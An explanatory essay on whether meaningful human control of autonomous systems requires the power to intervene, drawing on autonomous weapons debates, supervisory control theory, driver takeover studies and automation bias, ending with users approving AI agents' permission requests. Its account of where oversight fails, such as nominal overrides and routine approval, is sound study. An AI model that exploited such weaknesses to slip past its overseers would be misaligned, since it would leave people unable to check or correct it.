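# Does meaningful human control of an autonomous system require the ability to intervene?

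## The question and its terms

Meaningful human control is the kind of control that, many argue, humans must have over an autonomous system for its use to be acceptable and for someone to be responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and writers on driverless cars, medicine and artificial intelligence in general now use it too. They disagree about what such control consists of, and in particular whether a human must be able to stop or redirect the system once it is running.

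*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can complete a whole trip without help from its driver. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert and be ready to take it when a warning sounds, and the car cannot check whether the driver is paying attention. This car can be compared with a munition of the kind that the American think tank CNAS (2016) describes as fully autonomous. People program and launch the munition, which then picks its own targets over a wide area within the parameters they have set. The Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, comes close to this. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2014), lists it among deployed weapons that operate without human approval of each target. The comparison assumes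 that nobody can recall the fully autonomous munition after launch.

Which of the two is under human control can depend on the details. Most people would probably say the car, since its driver can seize the wheel. The driver may have been dozing, though, and get only one second's warning of a lorry across the road. The commander may have spent a week studying a patch of open sea that only warships use, know from tests how the munition behaves there, and have limited its search to twenty minutes. In that case, the commander has settled far more of what happens than the driver has. But if a hospital ship sails into the patch in the tenth minute, the commander can only watch, whereas a driver who was awake could have braked.

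### Autonomous systems and the loop

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once someone has started it, selects and carries out actions without a human command for each one. It need not be intelligent or able to learn. Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes on military technology, includes purely mechanical devices as well as those that run on AI. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a person flies an ordinary armed drone remotely and controls every use of its weapons. Such a drone is therefore not autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is.

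Military writers classify systems by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. An in-the-loop system acts only when a human approves the action. An on-the-loop system acts on its own, but a human can override it at any time. Nobody can guide or override an off-the-loop system after deployment. Many armed forces already use on-the-loop weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, mention devices that shoot down rockets aimed at vehicles, and automatic air-defence modes for when too many missiles arrive at once. The car is also an on-the-loop system, and the munition is an off-the-loop one. Engineers call the usual on-the-loop arrangement "supervisory control", in which a human instructs the system, monitors it and steps in when needed.

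A position on this scale is a poor guide to how much the human can do in practice. Intervention capacity is the ability of a human to stop, redirect or take over a system while it is operating. It is nominal if a means of stopping the system exists, and effective if a human also has the information, time, skill and authority to use that means before harm is done. The dozing driver has only nominal capacity, and the same may be true of an attentive driver. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues note in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that a driver may not have enough time to react when the automation meets a situation it cannot handle, and that the pilot of an unmanned aircraft may have only a split second to decide on a strike.

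### The responsibility gap

People generally do not hold someone responsible for what that person could not control. Matthias (2004) starts from this principle in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that the operator is responsible while a machine works as its maker specified, because the maker has transferred control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. For example, someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is solely to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

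Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, the vehicle falls into a hole, and nobody would blame the technician. He then gives the vehicle a program that learns from the terrain it has crossed. It falls into a hole again because of what it learned on Mars, and the programmer can fairly reply that the algorithm was appropriate and free of mistakes. In another case, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented it. Matthias argues that there is a responsibility gap wherever nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

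In Matthias's cases, the technician loses the ability to act in time, and the lift's manufacturer loses the ability to foresee what the lift will do. A working override would help the technician but would do little for a manufacturer who is far from the building and has no reason to expect trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* stresses intervention in its version of the argument, which holds that the less people can directly control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Matthias mostly stresses prediction. The responsibility gap therefore does not establish on its own that someone must be able to intervene, since better foresight might also close some of it.

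He also does not think that adding a human overseer is a general remedy. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert who checked every diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but places with such an expert would not need the program.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the same problem for weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, the programmer and the commander may both have a fair excuse, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

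### How the phrase began and spread

Both supporters and critics of autonomous weapons had long used the term "human control", and UNIDIR finds it in a 2012 United States defence directive. The word "meaningful" was added in 2013, during a dispute over British policy. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided that the controlling system properly applied the principles of humanitarian law. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, nonetheless assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

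Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side and asked the government to explain what sort of control it meant. Article 36 is a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons; Wood credits the phrase to Richard Moyes, its managing partner. The organisation released the paper on 23 April 2013, on the occasion of the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and announced it in a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Its demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and it named three requirements without claiming that the list was complete:

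- Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and the reason why any particular object has come up as a target.
- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 added that merely setting the parameters of a mission was "clearly not sufficient". It also held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each require fresh consideration.

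The three requirements do not include a power to halt an attack already under way. Three years later, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper drafted by Roff and Moyes, included the potential for timely intervention among the key elements of human control. So even the people who introduced the phrase did not at first explicitly demand an override, although they did require a human decision for each attack, which limits how much a weapon can do before a human has to make another decision.

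By then the phrase had caught on. At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on the concept. UNIDIR noticed at once that people understood it in two different ways. Some took it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack. Others thought that good design could provide control without a human in the loop for each attack, so long as the system worked reliably and predictably. The disagreement has lasted, though official bodies have since changed their terms and UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

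Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list non-military work on meaningful human control in automated vehicles, lorry convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Much of this work builds on a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). In this theory, control depends on whether the system responds to human reasons (tracking) and whether some human understands the system and can answer for it (tracing).

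### What the control is for

People want control over autonomous systems for different purposes, and whether that control requires the ability to intervene may depend on the purpose.

Safety is the most obvious reason for human control. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a faulty autonomous weapon might select and attack a large number of wrong targets before anyone dealt with the fault. If safety is all that matters, the human should be placed wherever the fewest people come to harm, and where that is is an empirical question. Safety would then be a reason to keep an override that prevents accidents, but to remove one that operators mostly use to countermand correct decisions.

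Responsibility instead requires a person who knew enough and decided freely enough to answer for the result. That person might be the commander who launched the munition or an engineer who approved a design years earlier, and neither has to be watching when the harm occurs. The driver of the car should be watching, but it may be unfair to blame a driver who had one second to react.

Others appeal to dignity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven record the objection that it is wrong in principle to leave a human being's life or death to a machine, no matter how advanced the machine is. Making the machine more accurate does not answer this objection, and an abort button may not either. If the operator lets the weapon proceed without considering the person it is about to kill, no human has decided on that death, even though one could have prevented it. People who raise this objection may therefore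 want a human in the loop and consider a human on the loop a poor substitute.

The last consideration is legitimate authority. Decisions on parole, welfare benefits or the use of force belong to particular offices, and the people subject to them may have a claim to understand and challenge them. For example, a prisoner kept in jail because of a risk score needs a judge who can set the score aside, perhaps weeks after the program has run, and would not be helped by an off switch in the vendor's office.

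Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of the purpose of meaningful human control, and the choice between them can affect whether an override is needed. On the first view, meaningful human control is only a principle for designing and using weapons so that their use complies with the existing laws of war. Someone who holds this view can give up an override once other safeguards secure compliance. On the second, which they call maximalist, it is a separate requirement, and a weapon that failed it should be illegal even if it could be used lawfully in every other respect. A maximalist therefore can't give up an override just because other safeguards secure compliance, and has to explain what human control adds beyond compliance.

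### What "necessary" could mean

Almost everyone agrees that the ability to intervene is not enough for meaningful control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports that the literature has converged on the view that "mere" human control is insufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. This person is in the loop but controls very little. Such examples show that the ability to intervene is insufficient, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. Similarly, a driver who cannot react in time lacks control despite having a steering wheel, but it does not follow that the driver would have control without one. Refuting the claim that the ability to intervene is necessary requires an example of a system that nobody can stop but that is still under meaningful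 human control. The munition is a candidate, and the two sides dispute whether it qualifies.

Whether control requires the ability to intervene also depends on who must have that ability. It might have to be the operator, such as the driver or the weapon's crew, or it might be enough that somebody can intervene, such as a remote control centre or a manufacturer able to disable a whole fleet. In places, Roff and Moyes are even more permissive. They ask for timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human", and allow that "timely" may mean picoseconds. No human can act that fast, so another machine would have to intervene. Yet they also require that some person be capable of action and intervention. In such a case, the two requirements can both be met only if the person acts at a different point from the machine, for example by switching the process off later or by designing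 the safeguard beforehand.

Strictly speaking, intervention capacity exists only while a system is operating, but many arguments for human control concern what happens earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a disagreement about this earlier stage. Roorda thinks that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing the means can preserve meaningful human control, whereas O'Connell and Asaro insist on an operator who takes a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Even that decision comes before launch, so it is compatible with a missile that nobody can recall. Horowitz and Scharre regard a present-day fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range as having meaningful control, although the pilot relies wholly on sensors and computers to find the target and computers then guide the missile. If they are right, control over an attack does not require that a human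 choose the missile's course after firing. Their example does not settle whether a human has meaningful control over a weapon that searches for hours.

The kind of intervention available to the human also matters. A veto cancels an action, as when a crew orders a defensive gun to hold its fire. This may be enough for a munition that can drop harmlessly into the sea. A veto is less useful on a motorway, because a car that stops dead in the fast lane may kill its passengers. Somebody must be able to redirect the car to the hard shoulder or take over the steering. Taking over requires far more skill and awareness than pressing a button.

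Writers less often state which kind of necessity they mean. The constitutive claim is that the ability to intervene is part of what control is, so nobody controls an unstoppable munition, however well it behaves. The instrumental claim is that control consists in something else, and people need the ability to intervene, in given conditions, to achieve or keep it. One clear case of meaningful control without the ability to intervene would refute the constitutive claim, whatever the accident record showed. The instrumental claim could still be true, because it applies only to some systems and settings. Whether it holds depends on how reliable a system is, how quickly its surroundings change and how well people use an override. Wood complains that certain accounts of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise", because they implicitly rule out every fully autonomous deployment. That complaint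 is fair against anyone who includes the ability to intervene in the definition without arguing for it. Someone who makes only the instrumental claim may favour a ban on the same weapons, but must show that people would in fact lose control of them without an override.

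## Supervisory control: monitoring a system and being able to override it

The view that control requires the ability to intervene fits most naturally with supervisory control, a model that engineers developed largely for machines working where people could not safely go. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares the human supervisor to someone who runs an office, giving general directives to staff who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff.

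### From manual to supervisory control

In manual control, the human closes the loop between what the machine is doing and what it should be doing. A driver, for example, sees the car drift, turns the wheel slightly, sees the effect and corrects again. In supervisory control, in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, the computer closes this loop with its own sensors and motors. The human sets the initial conditions, adjusts them occasionally and receives information back. A very simple case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the closing doors.

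The change was gradual. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to shape the model, lists six stages in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay whose history stops at 1985. At first, a person works on the task directly. Displays and controls then come between the person and the task, followed by computers that improve the displayed information and automate parts of the work. Later the computers also get their own sensors and motors, with which they can close the control loop. In the sixth stage, one person supervises several machines, possibly from far away.

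Automation also changes what happens when the human does nothing. An ordinary car soon leaves the road if the driver lets go of the wheel, so it needs the driver all the time, and the question of an override hardly arises. An automated car keeps driving whether or not anyone is paying attention, so a human who wants to change what it is doing has to interrupt it, and may not have the means to do so.

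Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that supervisory control offered a way around the signal delay in operating distant machines. The technician who steers Matthias's Mars vehicle faces such a delay. Supervisory control also helped where there was no delay but the machine had to react faster than a distant operator could, for example to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. This history counts somewhat against the view that intervention is the core of supervisory control, since engineers adopted it partly for situations in which a human could not have intervened in time.

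### The five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions. Suppose that an operator on a ship wants a robotic arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt. The definitions are those of Sheridan and Hennessy, applied to this case:

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop.
- Teaching, which they call instructing, is programming the plan into the computer: give the nut half a turn, pull, and repeat if it does not come off.
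- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and making minor adjustments while it continues, such as lowering the force of the grip.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic operation to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. The operator might see the bolt bending and halt the arm.
- Learning is drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

Only monitoring and intervening take place while the system runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes this division explicit for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. It assigns planning and teaching to a phase before the agent acts, and learning to an inspection phase afterwards. The boundaries are less clear in a plant that runs for months. Sheridan and Hennessy describe feedback from intervening to instructing, so an operator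 may halt one task, give the computer new instructions and let it continue. A later list of the functions, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds a step, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening.

In this model, monitoring and overriding are therefore only part of what a supervisor does. Sheridan expected that the human would eventually be left with only planning, setting goals and teaching. Whether those functions alone could amount to control is a separate question.

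### Levels of automation and the end of the veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Later writers usually reproduce a shortened version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) print and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The last column below shows what each level leaves to the human.

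| Level | What the computer does | What the human can do about the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | Choose among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approve or refuse |
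| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | Veto the action in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Ask about it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it "decides" to | Wait for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Nothing |

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6, which is the last level that allows a veto. From level 7 onwards, the human can at most expect to be told what the computer has done.

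In the original table, according to Johnson and colleagues, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the shortened version allows only "a restricted time to veto". A system that gave its operator a tenth of a second would fit the shortened version but not the original. People who cite level 6 as proof that a human can still stop the system may therefore be describing only a nominal capacity to intervene.

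A human who cannot veto a system's individual steps may still be able to intervene in the overall process. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities. An automated car makes each small steering correction at level 7 or above, since the driver gets no chance to veto it, but the driver can still seize the wheel and prevent any further corrections. Losing the veto over each step removes the ability to intervene only where a single step does the harm, as with the release of a bomb, or where the steps follow each other too fast for anyone to stop the next one.

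A lower level also doesn't always mean more human control. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when the computer filters the options and the human has no other way of knowing what they are. At level 3, a doctor who picks from three treatments preselected by a program makes the final choice, but may have less influence on the result than a well-informed colleague with a veto at level 6.

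### What makes an override effective

The scale shows where a veto exists but not whether a human could use it well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer first needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For a program that assesses university applications, the ability to disregard the output and report the fault may be enough. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking actions that the workplace ignores by default.

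Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer must know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, which nobody could have. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it and sees the process through the computer. For example, an operator deciding whether to trust a warning light depends on the machine for evidence that the machine is failing.

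Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion, alcohol or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the four conditions and recommends stimulating tasks and more autonomy for overseers.

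The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions program could overwrite its results to disadvantage applicants of colour, and would then be a source of risk.

Effective intervention capacity seems to require only the first three conditions. The fourth, fitting intentions, affects whether a person will use that capacity well. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian is as able to brake as any other driver, which is why others blame that driver. Sterz and colleagues make the same distinction when they equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility and add fitting intentions to get effective oversight.

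But their notion of causal power covers more than the ability to intervene. It includes influence on a system's effects as well as its operation, and they mention reversing faulty decisions. An admissions committee that sets aside a program's ranking a week after the program has finished running has causal power in this sense, although it never stopped or redirected the program. So someone can accept their four conditions without accepting that control always requires an override. On their account, an override is necessary when nobody can undo the harm afterwards and there is no other way to prevent it.

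### The timing condition

Sterz and colleagues add that extreme time pressure can destroy causal power, for instance if the option to overwrite an output exists only for a split second. More exactly, an intervention prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time left until the harm becomes unavoidable.

Because the four times on the left add up, shortening one may not help if another is too long. The signal delay alone prevents Matthias's technician from saving the Mars vehicle, however alert and decisive the technician is. Sheridan and Hennessy report that in nuclear power stations, extreme abnormalities trigger the main safety systems electronically, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

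In an illustrative case, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) under automatic control when an obstacle that the system has missed becomes visible 120 m ahead. The brakes can slow the car by 7 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 900/14, or about 64 m. That leaves 56 m, which the car covers in about 1.9 seconds. The driver must begin braking within that time, which also has to include any delay in the brakes.

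If braking begins after 2.5 seconds, the car has already covered 75 m and the obstacle is only 45 m away. The square of the speed on impact is 900 − 2 × 7 × 45 = 270, so the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or nearly 60 km/h. This happens even though the driver noticed the danger, made the right decision and pressed a pedal that worked.

Braking still helped, because without it the car would have hit the obstacle at 30 m/s, with more than three times the energy. Effective capacity therefore depends on which harm is in question. This driver could not prevent the collision but could make it less severe, and after four seconds could have done neither.

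How long drivers need has to be measured, but the example already shows that much depends on things other than the driver. If the driver looks up only when a warning sounds, and it sounds 90 m from the obstacle, the driver has less than a second to start braking. At 27 m/s instead of 30, the same driver with the same 2.5-second delay would have stopped just in time. Whoever chose the cruising speed therefore helped determine in advance whether the override would work. The number of machines one person supervises also matters, since someone watching six screens will tend to notice trouble later than someone watching one.

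### The argument from the spectator

An overseer who misses the deadline for preventing a harm is in much the same position, for that harm, as one with no override. Sterz and colleagues write that it is not enough to be a "mere observer", who can watch a risk materialise but cannot reduce it. This is probably the best argument that control requires the ability to intervene.

Suppose two engineers in the control room of a chemical plant have the same training, watch the same display and are equally keen to prevent an accident. The first has a working shutdown switch. The second has a disconnected one, she knows it, and nobody would hear her if she called out. On a normal day both only watch. If the pressure in a tank rises, the first can shut the plant down, while the second can only see what happens. It is natural to say that only the first engineer has control over the plant. Since the two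 have equal knowledge, attention and good will, the difference seems to lie in the power to intervene.

This supports the constitutive claim, not just the instrumental one. The argument does not depend on how often accidents happen or how well people use switches, and the second engineer lacks control even on a day when nothing goes wrong. There is some evidence that people in her position see themselves this way. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had a choice. These feelings are consistent with the verdict on the two engineers, though they do not settle who was in control.

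The obvious reply is that the second engineer neither planned nor started the process, whereas the commander who launched the munition did both. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, which includes whether an operator can override the machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far one can trust the machine's performance. The commander may well have indirect control. The example of the two engineers shows that monitoring without the power to intervene is not control, but it does not yet show that someone who shaped the process beforehand lacks control.

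To extend the argument to the commander, its defender has to add that control over a process must last as long as the process does. The hospital ship case is a good reason to think so. When the ship sails into the area in the tenth minute, the commander learns something that would have changed the decision to launch, and has the authority and the wish to call off the attack, but cannot change what the munition does. In this respect the commander is in the same position as the second engineer. The commander may still have to answer for the launch, just as someone who posts an angry letter has to answer for it when it arrives, but few people would say that the sender controls the letter while it is in the post.

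## How well people use an override

The example of the two engineers assumes that the first one will see the pressure rise and reach for her switch. In tests, many people who supervise machines notice trouble late or miss it, and some notice it but trust the machine anyway. Most of the measurements come from studies of drivers, partly because a takeover is easy to time and drivers can fail in a simulator without hurting anyone.

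### Watching for rare events

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published laboratory studies in which people watched for brief, occasional signals and missed more of them the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of later research, describes this decline as robust after the first half hour. In three early experiments from different laboratories, with watches of up to two hours, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

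Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A carmaker that only tells drivers to stay alert is therefore relying on the measure that did not work in these experiments.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer can tell a signal from the background. It is calculated as the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, divided by the standard deviation. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. One study published in 1963 found that the criterion rose during the watch, and another published that year found that d′ fell. Observers may also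 stop attending, by looking away or daydreaming, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of a higher criterion and a lower d′. The cause probably matters for the design of an override, because a supervisor who has become reluctant to act on weak evidence might act sooner if false alarms carried no penalty, but one whose mind has wandered needs an interruption.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the same decline affects drivers of a simulated automated car, who also have to wait for rare and unpredictable events. The drivers noticed 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, and their reactions tended to slow, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

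Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers had to spot vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, a hazard the automation could not detect, and distinguish them from vehicles stopped safely. Accuracy in the first ten minutes was at best about 88 per cent, so even fresh drivers who knew what to look for made mistakes. Over 40 minutes, accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent.

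Hazards that the automation cannot handle are probably much rarer on a real road than in a simulator, which would make watching for them even duller. But a real driver can get hurt, and fear may keep some people more alert than they would be in an experiment.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to intervene after a critical event or a request to take over, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

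Much of that range reflects how long the drivers had. The slowest group was responding to a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry. In highly urgent conditions, mostly those with eight seconds or less before a collision, the average was 2.25 seconds. Comparisons within studies show what else matters:

- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average.
- A warning by sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one, though only a few studies made this comparison.
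- Having already taken over once in the experiment saved a full second. Many drivers will meet their first real emergency without that rehearsal.

In the earlier calculation, a car travels at 30 m/s towards an obstacle 120 m away, and the driver has to start braking within about 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A driver who needs 2.25 seconds hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (46 km/h), and one who needs 2.72 seconds hits it at about 19 m/s (nearly 70 km/h).

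Takeover times recorded in real cars are shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, one of which gives data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. With a 1.14-second takeover, the same car stops with more than 20 m to spare. So whether the driver in the example has an effective override or only a nominal one depends on which figure fits ordinary drivers. The manufacturers' drivers may well have been expecting failures. Participants in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, nearly all of which used simulators, also knew that something was likely to happen.

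Average takeover times also hide the slow drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Giving everyone more time helps only up to a point, because Liang and colleagues warn that if the car asks them to take over too early, drivers may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest that the car predict how long its own driver will need and add a buffer.

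### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars on ordinary roads. Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 of these more closely, excluding those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

Taking over did not make the car safe at once. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

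The reason is partly mechanical. Time to collision rises only when the car is decelerating, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. If a gap of 40 m is closing at 10 m/s, that threshold is 10²/40 = 2.5 m/s². A driver who has touched the brake but not yet reached this deceleration has intervened, but the time to collision is still falling.

Even so, Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over once the car had stopped gaining on the other vehicle or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level.

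Some of these interventions very probably prevented a crash. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical cases, 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. Wang and Zhou could not establish why. If the automation was relying on the same signals, the driver saw something that the car had failed to register, and an override is meant for such cases.

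The data have two weaknesses as evidence that overrides work. We don't know what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, since the automation or an emergency brake might have acted later. Every record also involves a takeover, so a driver who never noticed the danger may not appear in the data. Drivers who intervene mostly seem to do so in time, but the share of drivers who fail to intervene is unknown.

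### Feeling in control

Drivers often find an override reassuring. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They looked for remarks about safety and classified whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, which is their version of the tracking condition.

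In all 21 instances in which drivers said the car's braking made them feel unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. But it had also failed to do so in 7 of the 26 instances in which they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could take over quickly. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking. For such drivers, the override compensated for the car's failure to respond to their reasons. The numbers are small, though, and people who volunteer to test such software are unlikely to be typical.

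In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both feelings and behaviour. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 sat in a virtual-reality simulator while an automated car overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the participant had to turn the wheel to prevent a crash. The experiment compared haptic shared control, in which driver and automation both applied force to the wheel all the time, with traded control, in which the automation gave way once the driver turned the wheel with enough force. After each trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

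With shared control, people reacted sooner and kept a longer time to collision. But participants felt more in control when they had reacted more slowly (p = 0.01), the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like control. Complacency does not explain the result well, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. People who took over more often did not feel detectably more responsible.

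George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because their sample was small and uniform. If the finding holds up, a manufacturer cannot show that its override is effective by asking drivers whether they feel in control. The experiment also cannot settle whether control requires the ability to intervene, because its questionnaire is based on part of the claim in dispute. The questions come from four properties of meaningful human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, one of which is that humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.

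### Deferring to the machine

A supervisor can look at the right thing at the right moment and still accept a system's mistake, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 46%, so experience reduced the bias but much of it remained.

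Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, suspects that developers unintentionally build such deference into their systems. They test a weapon together with its operator, and when the pair makes mistakes, they often change what the operator sees. She imagines a targeting program that identifies objects better than people do. The testers distrust it whenever a target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. After the developers remove the misleading detail from the display, the testers agree with the program more often and are more often right.

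Each of these changes may improve accuracy, and Davidovic does not object to that. She worries that the operator now approves because the developers have adjusted the screen until operators approve. The example is hypothetical, but the problem is real. If the object is one day a real school bus, the operator will still have the time and authority to refuse, but will no longer have the information that would give them a reason to. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the developers have reduced the overseer's epistemic access to make the overseer more reliable on average.

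### Approving what AI agents do

Users of AI agents may have to decide many times an hour whether to trust the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure alone does not prove that people approve without thinking. If 93% of the requests were harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. Measuring the quality of the supervision requires knowing how many of the harmful requests users refuse. Dratsch and colleagues could make this kind of measurement because they had planted the errors themselves.

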